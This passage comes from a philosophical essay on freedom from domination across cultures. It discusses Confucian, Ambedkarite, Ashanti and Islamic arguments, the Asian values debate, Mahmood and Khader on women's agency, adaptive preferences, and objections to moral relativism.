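Sungmoon Kim is warier of government by the virtuous. In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), he would let the law promote Confucian values such as filial piety, but only for reasons that citizens of other faiths can also accept, and only if everyone has equal citizenship and constitutional rights. People would need an equal say over what filial piety should mean today, but they would not have to admire people who distance themselves from family and tradition. Of the Confucian positions here, Kim's comes closest to freedom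 from domination for everyone by combining Confucian values with democratic equality.

### Ambedkar on caste

Confucian reformers can keep most of their tradition, but B. R. Ambedkar thought Hindu reformers could not keep most of theirs. Ambedkar came from an "untouchable" caste and later led the drafting of India's constitution. He wrote *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) as a speech for a reform group in Lahore, which cancelled the event after seeing the text.

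Ambedkar argues that caste divides labourers as well as labour, which is all its defenders said it divided, because it fixes a person's occupation at birth and ranks it. He defines slaves as people "forced to accept from others the purposes which control their conduct", which can happen where no one legally owns anyone. Even a sweeper with a polite employer does that work because other people decided he would.

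Ambedkar thinks caste is so durable because it subjects people by degrees, in what he calls a "graded system of sovereignties". Nearly every caste has another beneath it, takes some comfort from that, and would lose something if caste were abolished altogether. A weaver may therefore hate the landowner's power over him and still defend his own power over the sweeper, which a simple picture of masters and slaves leaves out. If reformers asked each caste only whether it wanted to be free of those above it, every caste would agree, but the sweeper would gain nothing from their agreement.

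Gandhi replied in his newspaper that Ambedkar had judged Hinduism by its worst examples. He held that people should follow their ancestral callings but no calling ranks above another, so the sweeper deserves as much honour as the priest. Equal honour would answer Kolodny's complaint about people being set beneath others, but it leaves open who could stop the sweeper's neighbours from interfering if his son wanted to become a priest.

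Ambedkar's argument supports freedom from domination for everyone more clearly than anything in the Confucian classics. It is harder to say whether he found it in an Indian tradition. He had studied under the American philosopher John Dewey, and the definition of slavery echoes a line of Plato's that Dewey liked to quote. Ambedkar told Hindus that they could find principles of liberty and equality in the Upanishads, but also that they would have to stop treating their scriptures as sacred law. In a radio talk in 1954 he said he had learned liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution. Two years later he and several hundred thousand followers became Buddhists. People are supposed to be able to reach a common value without first converting to another outlook. Ambedkar did convert, though to a religion that began in India.

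### Consensus among the Ashanti

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu looked for support in political practice instead of scripture. His essay "Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics" (1995) concerns the Ashanti of what is now Ghana. Each lineage chose a head, usually someone senior with a reputation for wisdom and good argument. The heads formed a council under a chief, and they talked until they agreed. The chief could not impose his own wishes on them. K. A. Busia, a sociologist and later prime minister of Ghana, recorded that people publicly warned a new chief, among other things, not to be greedy, call people fools or act on his own initiative. They could remove him if he ignored these warnings.

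Wiredu contrasts this with majority rule. A party with 49% of the votes may lose every decision for years, so its supporters have representatives but no influence on what the government does. He thinks people have a right to a say in each decision that affects them, and that only consensus can provide it. People can reach consensus while holding different opinions, as long as those who still disagree accept the group's plan. They are more likely to accept it if the others have changed it to meet some of their objections.

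This is a check on power, not just a request for kindness, because neither the chief nor a majority of lineages could simply override the rest. It addresses the danger, which also worries republicans, of a permanent minority at the mercy of a permanent majority. Wiredu distinguishes it from the one-party states that some African leaders defended as traditional. He regards those as a perversion of consensus, since people who disagreed with the ruling party could not safely say so.

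The Ashanti system protected lineages better than it protected the individuals in them. A young woman depended on the head of her lineage to speak for her. The Ashanti also kept slaves, who had no comparable voice. Requiring everyone to agree before anything changes also favors people who prefer the status quo. If wives wanted to end their husbands' power to veto their journeys, a few lineage heads who held that power could preserve it by withholding their agreement.

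The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze doubts Wiredu's belief that people's deepest interests are always compatible. He also thinks the chiefs' authority depended partly on beliefs about sacred ancestors that many citizens no longer share. Wiredu wanted to adapt the system for a modern state without parties, in which everyone would be represented. That could extend to everyone the freedom from domination that the historical practice supported for people whose lineage would take up their cause.

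### No lords besides God

Muslims can object to human masters on the ground that people already have God as their master. The Qur'an invites Jews and Christians to agree with Muslims that none of them will take others as lords besides God (3:64). It also describes God as the one nobody questions about what he does (21:23). A ruler who answers to no one therefore claims a position that belongs to God.

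The Shia cleric Muhammad Husayn Na'ini developed this argument in 1909, during Iran's Constitutional Revolution. Shia Muslims of his school believe that the right to rule belongs to an Imam who has been hidden since the ninth century. Na'ini argued that an absolute king wrongs God by claiming unlimited authority, the Imam by taking his place, and the people by treating them as property. A constitution and a parliament cannot remove the wrong to the Imam, but they can remove the other two. Unlike most religious criticism of tyrants, this argument does not depend on whether the king is cruel. Even a gentle king claims God's authority if he answers to nobody, so Na'ini objects to domination itself.

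The American scholar Amina Wadud applies the same reasoning to marriage. In *Inside the Gender Jihad* (2006), she argues that if only God is above human beings, men and women are on the same level, and a man who sets himself over a woman puts himself between her and God. Her argument would apply even to the husband who has never used his veto. Verse 4:34 of the Qur'an is a difficulty for her, because classical jurists generally took it to give husbands authority over their wives, and many Muslims reject her interpretation of it.

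Cohen, who learned much of his account from the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl, extends the argument to people whose beliefs seem wrong. He distinguishes God's law from human interpretations of it, which can be mistaken, and says that treating the two as the same is a kind of idolatry. Final judgement on a person's faith also belongs to God, and the Qur'an (2:256) forbids compulsion in religion. So people should have basic rights even if their neighbours think they have misunderstood God's commands.

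In *Milestones* (1964), the Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb presents Islam as a declaration that frees people from servitude to other people, but he rejects the liberal conclusion. He argues that humans may not make fundamental law at all, and that an elected parliament that does so usurps God's authority just as a king would. In his view, people become free by living under the law God has already given. Cohen notes that on a view like this, rights would probably extend only to people who can be expected to act rightly. For example, only people with correct opinions would have freedom of opinion.

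Qutb's society would have no kings above the law, and its rulers might dominate few people on Lovett's account, in which domination depends only on whether known rules bind the powerful. But someone would have to decide what God's law requires in disputed cases, and citizens who disagreed with the decision could not vote that person out or appeal to anyone else. Qutb therefore leaves people exposed to a different kind of domination from the one he opposes. Na'ini's version, which keeps a parliament to question those in power, protects more people, and Wadud's also protects wives.

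Michael Ignatieff doubts that Islamic and Western traditions can agree on much of substance. He recalls that Saudi Arabia refused to ratify the Universal Declaration partly because it gave women free choice in marriage. Later attempts to combine the two traditions, he says, gave up what was vital to each, and the resulting consensus was "bland and unconvincing". That may be true of declarations that governments negotiate, but it is not true of Na'ini and Wadud, who base their whole case on God's sovereignty and concede nothing about it. The opposition they face comes from other Muslims. Fazlollah Nuri, a senior cleric in Tehran, argued that a parliament had no right to make laws for believers, and the constitutionalists hanged him in July 1909.

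## Weighing a culture's claim to reject autonomy

Nuri and Na'ini disagreed about whether their religion allowed a parliament. Similarly, an outsider told that a whole culture rejects freedom may be hearing only one side of an argument within it. But the claim may also be true, since autonomy is not everyone's ideal. The following five questions, best asked in order, help to judge such a claim.

1. What exactly does the culture reject: individualism, autonomy, or protection from arbitrary power?
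2. Who makes the claim, and what do they gain from it?
3. Can members of the culture disagree safely?
4. Did the power that people accept produce their acceptance?
5. Do those who are worst placed endorse the arrangement when they have other options?

The answer to question 1 may make the others unnecessary. People who reject individualism think a person's own interests should not come before the family's. People who reject autonomy see no special merit in examining the values they grew up with. Both groups can want protection from a violent uncle or a corrupt official, so neither view conflicts with freedom from domination. The other questions matter when someone claims people in a culture do not want that protection.

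### What Asian governments rejected

In the early 1990s, officials from several Asian governments argued that their societies put family, order and economic growth ahead of the individual freedoms that Western governments were urging on them. The best-known defender of these "Asian values" was Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. In *Culture Is Destiny*, a 1994 interview with Zakaria, Lee said that people in the East see the individual as part of a family, not as "pristine and separate". He compared the extended family to a life raft that had carried people through the fall of dynasties. He also thought Americans had expanded individual rights at the expense of public order.

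Lee rejected individualism, but he did not say that East Asians are content to live at a ruler's mercy. He admired the accountability of American officials and said that everyone is looking for a form of government that "is not oppressive". Some of his proposals are compatible with freedom from domination, depending on the details. He defended a law that lets an officer order a urine test for anyone who seems to be on drugs. A republican might accept this law if people could take an abusive officer to court. His idea of giving two votes to men over 40 with families is harder to accept, because it would give them more control over the government than other citizens.

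Singapore's government could also detain people without trial on security grounds, a power that family values do not explain. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal ruled that judges could examine whether the government had good reasons for a detention, and within two months parliament amended the constitution and the security law to stop them. If anything, people who believe that the family is the basis of society have an extra reason to want judges who can free a detained son. In a later TIME interview, *Lee Kuan Yew Reflects*, Lee partly attributed the lack of a strong opposition to the country's size. He said that two evenly matched teams would be ideal, but that a population of 4 million had at most 2,000 people fit for the top jobs.

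In spring 1993, 34 Asian and Pacific governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights. The United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration, is milder than its reputation. The governments agreed that human rights are universal and that nothing can justify violating them, and promised to end all discrimination against women. They added that rights must be considered with "national and regional particularities" in mind. They also opposed interference in their internal affairs and attempts to make aid depend on a country's human rights record.

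So the governments mainly rejected outside scrutiny, and republicans should have some sympathy with them. A poor country whose donors can withdraw aid at will is in much the same position as a tenant with a moody landlord. But the governments did not offer their own citizens similar protection. They said that people should seek remedies mainly through national institutions and each state should decide which human rights institutions to create. They were like the landowner who resents the governor's power over him but sees nothing wrong with his own power over the weaver.

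### Who spoke for Asia

The National Interest's *Asia's Fate* names Lee, along with a foreign ministry official and a diplomat, as members of a "Singapore School" that argued for these values in Western newspapers and journals. The governments at Bangkok included those of Iraq, Syria, Myanmar and North Korea, which had obvious reasons to want less scrutiny. Walsh (1993), in *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*, calls their declaration "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights".

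In *Is Culture Destiny?*, the South Korean opposition leader Kim Dae-jung (1994) makes the same complaint about Lee. He calls Lee's account of Asian culture "self-serving" and says authoritarian rulers are a bigger obstacle to democracy in Asia than the region's cultural heritage. He also disputes the idea that Asian governments leave social life to families. South Korea required every household to attend a monthly neighbourhood meeting to receive government directives, and Singapore even regulated chewing gum.

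Lee's critics had motives too. A military court had sentenced Kim to death in 1980, and he still hoped to become president, an office he took in 1998. Walsh worked for an Australian council of aid organisations that wanted governments to do more about human rights. A motive for making a claim does not make it false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other people.

Some of those witnesses had met in Bangkok days before the governments did. About 240 people from 110 non-governmental organisations in Asia and the Pacific issued a rival declaration, which Walsh reprints. They said that universal human rights have roots in many cultures and that people should not tolerate cultural practices that violate them, and they called patriarchy a form of slavery. But they were hardly individualists, since they said that rights protect groups and involve responsibilities to the community, and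 they criticised imperialism and the International Monetary Fund. In 1998, activists issued a further "peoples' charter", *Our Common Humanity*, in Kwangju, the South Korean city where soldiers had killed many pro-democracy protesters in 1980.

These activists were unelected, and they may have been more critical of tradition than most people in their countries. But their declarations show that people in Asia could reject both Western individualism and domination. The governments also disagreed among themselves. Japan's delegates said that expressing concern about grave abuses was not interference, and that Japan would take human rights into account when giving aid.

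According to The Independent, Thailand's prime minister told the governments meeting in Bangkok that changes in human rights practice must come "primarily from within". That is reasonable if people inside a country can safely ask for change, but in Singapore people who did so risked detention without trial. Kim therefore asks whether democracy ever had a chance in Singapore, given how Lee treated dissent.

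### Acceptance that power produces

Singapore did hold elections, and Lee's party has won every general election since 1959. Many voters were surely grateful for their rising incomes. But most Singaporeans live in government-built flats, and before the 1997 election the prime minister warned that districts that chose the opposition would be last in line for renovation. The ruling party won 65% of the vote. It is unclear how many of its voters approved of the government and how many feared that their district would have to wait.

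The British philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a way to think about such cases in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He starts from the idea that power cannot justify itself, so a state that claims authority over people owes each of them a justification. If they accept it, that usually counts in the state's favour. But under what he calls the critical theory principle, their acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified has produced it. If a master whips anyone who denies that some people are natural slaves, he can't cite his slaves' agreement as support.

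Williams says the difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" power. Children learn their morals from adults who have power over them and often benefit from what they teach. If that were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit kindness as well as obedience. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes a more usable version of the test, which is whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. We can look for evidence by, for instance, checking what people believe after they emigrate or after the penalty for doubting has gone. In Singapore, researchers could compare voters in government flats with similar voters in private housing, who had less to lose from the threat about renovation.

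This test does not require people to have examined their beliefs, so it does not reintroduce autonomy as a requirement. Someone who believes something only because her grandmother did can pass, provided she would still believe it if nobody could punish her for doubting it. Williams himself denies that the liberal state is founded on a liberal idea of the autonomous person.

Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle fits badly with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent to politics. If so, the principle needs other support. Freedom from domination could provide it, because people's approval can check a ruler only if the ruler cannot manufacture that approval.

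Lee's interview with Zakaria also contains some evidence about people with less power. One of the social problems Lee attributed to change was that educated women in Singapore were becoming financially independent and no longer needed to "put up with unhappy marriages". This suggests that some wives had stayed because they could not afford to leave. Wives who stayed when they could afford to leave are better evidence that women valued marriage.

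### What the defenders had right

Lee's remark about wives also supports his case for development. Singapore's income per person had overtaken Britain's by 1994, and growth gave many women wages of their own. A wife with a wage may be better protected from her husband than one with legal rights she cannot afford to use. At Bangkok, Indonesia's delegate asked how people could express their opinions freely if they could not read. Republicans should take this question seriously, because people who are poor or illiterate are easier to dominate.

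The defenders were also right that families look after many people whom governments neglect, and that people can live well without putting themselves first. Kim did not dispute the value of family. He and Lee quoted the same Confucian maxim, about cultivating oneself, ordering one's family and bringing peace to the world. Lee used it to explain self-reliance, and Kim used it to support democracy. In Noema's *The Sage of Singapore*, Lee himself says that Confucian communitarianism in mainland China had degenerated into nepotism and corruption. Officials are more likely to favour their relatives when nobody can hold them to account.

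Critics mainly answered that countries can develop without unchecked rulers. Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, points out that Lee's argument relies on a few selected countries. Someone could as easily cite Botswana, a democracy with one of the world's fastest-growing economies. Some statistical studies had linked political rights to slightly slower growth, and others had linked them to much faster growth, so Sen concludes that there may be no general relationship. Economists mostly credited East Asia's success to policies such as land reform, mass schooling and openness to trade, none of which requires an authoritarian government. Later evidence is less favourable to Lee. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run.

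Sen also argues that political rights matter most when things go wrong. He says that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because a government that faces critics and elections has to respond. The famine of 1958 to 1961 in China killed between 23 and 30 million people. At Bangkok, the lawyer Clarence Dias said that people who agree to have bread now and freedom later may end up with neither.

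Sen tries to show that freedom is not foreign to Asia by looking for parts of the idea in older texts. One part is valuing freedom for those who matter, and another is believing that everyone matters. Aristotle and Kautilya, an Indian minister of the fourth century BC, held the first view but not the second. Kautilya set penalties for forcing members of the upper classes into bondage but accepted the slavery of people who were already slaves. A century later, the emperor Ashoka came closer to including everyone by calling for tolerance of all sects and extending it to forest tribes.

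These examples show that tolerance has a long history in Asia. They are weaker evidence of concern about domination, because Ashoka was an absolute ruler who chose to be tolerant. So was Akbar, the sixteenth-century Mughal emperor who let his subjects change religion freely. His great-grandson Aurangzeb treated Hindus much worse, and they had no legal way to stop him. Sen considers Aurangzeb something of an exception among the Mughals, but a republican would say Hindus had depended on the emperor's goodwill even under tolerant emperors.

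Sen has a better argument against the claim that human rights are a tool of Western power, which is that the rights in dispute belong to Asians and cannot be cancelled by Western governments' guilt or hypocrisy. A Singaporean in detention does not lose her claim to a trial because an American president also thinks she should have one. The governments that had met at Bangkok accepted much of this in June 1993. Delegates kept the phrase about national and regional particularities in the Vienna Declaration of the United Nations (1993), but agreed that every state must protect all human rights whatever its cultural system, and that a lack of development does not excuse abuses.

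### The mosque movement in Cairo

It is easier to be suspicious of officials who praise obedience than of people who obey. Williams says his principle has "an easy case" when people disadvantaged by a racial or sexual hierarchy accept its justification. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood described women whose case is harder.

Mahmood spent two years in the mid-1990s with women who met in Cairo's mosques to teach one another scripture and proper conduct. They came from poor and rich neighbourhoods, and many accepted that men have authority over women. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), she explains how they trained themselves in modesty, patience and fear of God. A woman who did not feel modest might veil and lower her eyes anyway, expecting the feeling to come with practice. Veiling was therefore a way to become modest as well as a sign of modesty.

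Feminist scholars often looked for women's agency in the ways they resist men's power. Mahmood objects that this assumes everyone wants to be free of such power. She defines agency more broadly, as a capacity for action that can develop within relations of subordination. Her example is a pianist who becomes able to play by submitting to a teacher and to years of painful practice. In the same way, the women in the mosques worked hard to become people who could obey God well.

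This is a good argument against treating submission as a sign of passivity. But a person can have agency and still be dominated. A slave who skilfully manages his master's moods has plenty of agency, but his master can still sell him. The pianist's teacher, by contrast, has power only over her playing, and the pianist can find another teacher. To know whether a woman in the movement was dominated, we need to know what her husband, her father and the state could do to her, and we can't learn that from Mahmood's account of how the woman formed her character.

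### Opposing oppression without prescribing a way of life

The American philosopher Serene Khader argues that feminists can criticise such power without asking women to live like Westerners. In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2018), she defines feminism as opposition to sexist oppression. Many Western feminists have added the ideals of individualism, autonomy (meaning freedom from tradition) and the end of gender roles, but Khader thinks feminism requires none of them. As The Philosophers' Magazine puts it, saving people *from* something bad does not require saving them *to* one predetermined ideal. A girl who escapes a child marriage, for example, need not become a factory worker on subsistence wages.

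Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power*, thinks people easily confuse an ideal with its familiar form. Someone from a place where everyone eats rice might propose a right to rice when she means a right to adequate food. Similarly, some feminists measure women's independence by how often women divorce. But in rural Bangladesh, where nearly everyone marries and people depend heavily on their families, divorce may leave a woman worse off. Naila Kabeer found that many women there used income from small loans to bargain for a "divorce within marriage", in which they had less to do with their husbands. They kept the family life they valued while weakening their husbands' power over them.

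However, earning money does not always help. In a review of the book, Lai notes Khader's warning that some husbands contribute less to the household when their wives begin to earn. The wives then have more work and perhaps no more power.

Separate roles for men and women need not make women subordinate either. Khader cites Nkiru Nzegwu, who argues that Igbo society in Nigeria reserved some political offices for women, and that Western anthropologists overlooked these offices because they assumed that power lay in the men's institutions. Colonial rulers in Africa often reduced women's power by choosing only men for formal political roles and treating land as men's property.

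But Khader does object to the idea that wives should specialise in housework and defer to their husbands. As Herr (2019) explains, Khader thinks this arrangement makes wives more vulnerable than their husbands and leads to unequal shares within the household. This is close to a republican objection, since a wife who cannot support herself has to keep her husband happy. Khader judges traditional religious views by their effects too, so she thinks Mahmood was wrong to defer to the women in the mosques.

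Khader's position also recognizes that a practice can improve an unjust situation without making it just, a distinction that critics of a custom often miss. In a dispute about veiling, Bonnie Honig, citing Leila Ahmed, argued that veiling can give women some power. Susan Okin replied that a society in which women cannot work without covering themselves is not an empowering one. Khader points out that Ahmed had not said it was. Ahmed had claimed that the veil might help women enter streets and offices where men and women still felt uncomfortable together.

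Herr shares Khader's opposition to imperialism but doubts that Khader has left Western ideals behind. Khader calls the prevailing list of human rights the closest thing we have to a universal list of advantages and disadvantages, but Herr replies that it rests on liberal values. Herr also thinks Khader gives sexism too much priority. Women in poorer countries often work alongside men in nationalist or pro-democracy movements and take up questions of gender along the way, so an outsider may not recognise their work as feminist. Lai similarly finds it odd that Khader's definition of feminism leaves out race and global power, since Khader's own examples depend on them.

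Herr's most serious objection is about who gets to judge. Khader holds that people can act with full agency and still perpetuate their own oppression, so respecting their agency is not enough. Herr thinks this implies that Western feminists can judge other women's oppression better than those women can. Alcoff (2020) also says, in *Khader’s minimalist, pluralist universalism*, that Khader leaves open who is entitled to formulate the universal.

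I think Khader is right that agency is not enough, because a person can be wrong about her own situation.

But outsiders can be wrong about it too, and usually know less. Focusing on freedom from domination reduces this problem, because an outsider mainly needs to know what power a husband has, not how his wife thinks. The outsider still has to decide which choices count as basic liberties, and Herr could reasonably ask who chose them.

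### When a preference is adaptive

People who doubt what a woman says about her own life often call her preference adaptive, meaning that she has learned to like the limits imposed on her. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A standard example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. The widows were probably no healthier, but they seem to have learned to expect little and not to complain.

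Critics can misuse the term "adaptive preference" by applying it to any preference they dislike. If a critic assumes that a woman who takes off her veil is choosing freely and a woman who keeps it on has adapted, nothing either woman says could prove the critic wrong. Everyone adapts to some extent, and often sensibly, as when a person of average talent stops wanting to be a concert pianist. Critics have adapted too. Khader cites Joan Scott's argument that many French people saw the headscarf as sexist but could not see the sexism in their own expectation that women display themselves in public. Khader warns against confusing what is unfamiliar with what is unacceptable.

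A reasonable rule is to call a preference adaptive only if both of these conditions hold:

- Someone has removed or penalised the alternatives, and we can show this without mentioning the preference itself.
- There is evidence that the person, or people in a similar position, want something else once the alternatives become safe and affordable.

The critic must also apply the rule to preferences she approves of. Lee's remark about unhappy marriages suggests that some Singaporean wives' acceptance of their marriages would meet both conditions. The Bangladeshi women's attachment to family life would not, because they kept it after they gained an income. Their earlier tolerance of their husbands' control might meet both.

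Even when the label fits, it justifies giving someone more options and asking her again, not overruling her. The widows near Calcutta needed doctors, enough food, and someone to ask about their health again afterwards.

### A verdict on one marriage

One of the women in Mahmood's book, whom she calls Abir, took up religious study and a full veil against her husband's wishes. He thought her piety was backward and threatened to take a second wife. Abir argued with him from scripture and played recorded sermons about death and hell at high volume. She said that her duty to obey God came before her duty to her husband, and did not claim a right to live as she chose.

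Abir rejected autonomy, at least as an ideal of choosing one's own values, but she put much effort into resisting her husband, so she did not reject protection from him. She also spoke for herself, and her husband gained nothing from the piety he was trying to stop. Within the movement she could discuss what scripture required, but disagreeing with her husband was risky because Egyptian law at the time let him divorce her without giving a reason, while to divorce him she would have had to prove in court that he had harmed her.

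Under Williams's principle, there is no good reason to call Abir's piety adaptive. Her husband's power cannot have produced it, because he used that power to oppose it. Educated women from wealthy neighbourhoods, who had other ways to live, also joined the movement. A state that forced Abir to unveil would therefore be interfering with one of her basic liberties.

By contrast, her husband dominated her through his power over the marriage, however devout she was and whether or not he carried out his threat. Even if Abir accepted this power as part of God's law, we could not easily tell whether the power itself had shaped her acceptance, because the legal system penalised wives who wanted to leave. In 2000 Egypt began to allow a wife to divorce without proving harm if she gave up her financial claims. Defenders of the new law cited a story in which the Prophet let a woman leave her husband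 by returning the garden he had given her. Many women have used the law, which suggests that at least some wives had stayed because they had no good way out, although it does not show what Abir wanted.

Abir could still choose to live by an ideal of obedience to her husband under the new law. If she could withdraw her obedience without ruinous consequences, she would control its terms, like the drinker who gave his friend the key to the drinks cupboard. A wife who cannot withdraw her obedience is dominated even if she gave it gladly. Abir might reply that God does not want any wife to be able to withdraw it. But she would then be asking for a law that binds other women too, and she cannot consent on their behalf.

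## Finding where relativism about values fails

A defender of Egypt's old divorce law could stop arguing about what Abir accepted and make a simpler point. Egyptians have their standards of right and wrong and foreigners have theirs, so foreigners should not judge Egyptian marriages. If this argument worked, it would protect a husband's power however he used it and whatever his wife thought of it. It combines three claims:

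1. Cultures disagree deeply about right and wrong (descriptive relativism).
2. Moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a culture or some other framework (metaethical relativism).
3. People should not judge other cultures' practices or interfere with them (normative relativism).

Only normative relativism protects the husband, and neither of the other claims entails it.

### Why disagreement does not require tolerance

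Cultures disagree about marriage and deference, though perhaps less about domination than it seems. But disagreement does not by itself make moral truth relative. Astronomers once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and some of them were wrong. People may disagree about a husband's veto because they have different beliefs about how dangerous travel is for women, or about what God commands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains, such people might share the same basic moral values. Even if no argument could settle a dispute, we might conclude that nobody knows the answer, or that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Relativists usually argue that relative truth is the best explanation of disagreements that persist among reasonable and well-informed people. They may be right, but they have to show that it explains those disagreements better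 than the alternatives do.

Practices can also differ when the underlying principle is the same. In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Both follow the principle of driving on the side that law and custom require. Likewise, Pettit's ideal requires different things for herders and tenants, but that alone does not make him a relativist.

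The relativity of moral truth does not imply that everyone should tolerate other cultures, because "people should tolerate other cultures" is itself a moral judgement. If all moral truth is relative, that judgement can be true only relative to some cultures. It would be false relative to a society of missionaries whose moral code requires them to convert everyone else. A relativist could say that tolerance is the one moral truth that holds everywhere, but he would then have to explain why tolerance is an exception and freedom from domination is not.

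People can also be tolerant without being relativists. Someone may think a custom is wrong everywhere and still believe that outsiders would do more harm than good by trying to stop it. Some psychological studies have found that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz counts this in relativism's favour. But a belief can make people tolerant without giving them a good reason to be. The extra tolerance may also be good or bad, depending on what they tolerate.

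### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

The best-known attempt to connect relativism with tolerance came from anthropologists. In 1947, while a United Nations commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO surveyed opinion on the subject. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a response. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he wrote it in a personal capacity. But the association's journal published it under the executive board's name, and people came to treat it as the association's position.

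The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) has three principles:

- People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences.
- Science has found no way to rank cultures by quality, which supports respecting their differences.
- Values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's beliefs will apply less well to humanity as a whole.

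Herskovits was mainly worried about colonialism. European powers still ruled most of Africa and parts of Asia, and he wrote that they had used the idea of the "white man's burden" to justify exploiting millions of people and denying them control of their own affairs. He feared that a declaration based on Western ideas of the individual and private property would serve the same purpose. He also pointed out that slave owners had helped to write the American Declaration of Independence.

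This is a strong complaint, but it does not depend on relativism. Herskovits objected to the way "men who have the power to enforce their commands" told colonised people that their way of life was inferior. A republican would call the colonisers' power domination. Herskovits thought the colonisers were wrong, although many of them believed in a civilising mission and were acting on their own culture's standards. To condemn them, he needed a value that applied to both the colonisers and the colonised.

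His principles don't fill this gap. If nobody can rank cultures, that is no more a reason to respect them all than to despise them all. A critic of the Iranian travel law doesn't need to rank Iranian culture as a whole, since she is criticising one law. Herskovits may be right that people cannot be free unless their group is, but a free group can still have unfree members. For example, a country that wins independence may keep the law that lets husbands forbid their wives to travel.

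The statement is most troubling for such wives when it proposes that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". A society could define a wife's freedom as obedience to her husband, which would leave her no grounds for complaint. Herskovits made an exception for governments that exclude their citizens from politics or try to conquer weaker peoples, and suggested appealing to their people's "underlying cultural values" to restrain them. In a 1948 reply, the anthropologist Julian Steward suspected that this passage was meant to exclude Germany from the statement's tolerance, and thought it undermined the whole position. He said anthropologists must either tolerate everything or fight intolerance and conquest in all their forms.

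Herskovits also gave some evidence for a common value. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Roosevelt and Churchill said they respected the right of all peoples to choose their own form of government. People around the world welcomed this, until they heard that it would not apply everywhere. Herskovits took this as evidence that people in very different cultures understand and want freedom. The people who welcomed the Charter were probably thinking of freedom from foreign rule, so their response is little evidence of what they thought about power between husbands and wives, but freedom from foreign rule is still a freedom from other people's power.

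By the 1990s many anthropologists were campaigning for the rights of vulnerable indigenous peoples, and in June 1999 members of the American Anthropological Association voted for a text very different from the 1947 statement. Anthropology News' *AAA Committee for Human Rights Plans Third Declaration* (2014) describes it as an implicit response to that statement. Under the new text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), people and groups have a right to realise their "capacity for culture" as long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. This includes changing their way of life as well as passing it on. If a society denies the opportunity to any of its own members, the association accepts a responsibility to "protest and oppose" this.

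The limit resembles Pettit's requirement that a basic liberty be one that everyone can exercise together. A husband cannot claim a right to his culture that leaves his wife no say in shaping hers. The anthropologists added collective rights and criticised the "abstract legal uniformity" of the Western tradition, so they didn't simply adopt Western liberalism. In 2020 the association again said that its members should stand with people whose rights others violate, including through inequalities of power, but also that no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of rights on another. A vote cannot refute relativism, but in its later statements the association kept Herskovits's opposition to colonial rule without his claim that each society defines its members' freedom.

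### Williams's argument against a duty of tolerance

The most famous objection to deriving tolerance from relativism appeared in Bernard Williams's book *Morality* (1972). In a short chapter called *Interlude*, Williams discusses what he calls "vulgar" relativism. Its supporters hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and that a practice is right for a society if it helps the society function. They conclude that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

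Williams says this is inconsistent, because the conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that the definition rules out. In his example, a relativist starts by saying that human sacrifice was right *for the Ashanti* and concludes that outsiders had no business interfering. But under the definition, he can say only that not interfering was right *for the outsiders' society*, meaning that it helped their society to function. That is not what he meant, and it may not be true. Likewise, a Swedish relativist could say that Sweden should ignore Iran's travel law only if doing so was good for Sweden, which might depend on the price of oil.

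The idea that a practice helps a society to function has its own problems. If we define a society partly by its values, it trivially cannot survive without them. If we mean that the people and their descendants survive, they can usually do so without a particular custom. Williams mentions Welsh nationalists who sometimes gave the impression that forgetting the Welsh language would be literally lethal. He takes seriously a claim between these extremes, that people who lose certain institutions may live on but be rootless and hopeless. If ending the husband's veto would do that to Iranian families, a reformer would need to know it, but she would still have to weigh this harm against the harm of keeping the veto.

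Williams accepts that outsiders have often interfered when they should not have, and with more brutality than they were trying to stop. The Spanish soldiers who reached Mexico with Cortés were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. Williams argues that saying they had no right to be there is itself a non-relative moral judgement, and that it does not settle what they should have done once there. A burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder someone may intervene even though he is trespassing.

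A more careful relativist can avoid the inconsistency by saying only that her own standards require people to leave other cultures alone, not that everyone's do. But then her tolerance comes from those standards, not from relativism, and she probably has other standards too. If she also thinks that nobody should live at another's mercy, she must decide which standard matters more when the two conflict.

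David Wong suggested in 1984 how relativism could strengthen an existing commitment to tolerance. He proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were reasonable and well informed. If another society restricts the press for the good of the community, and its members have no reason to accept our belief in free speech, we may be unable to justify interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept Wong's principle.

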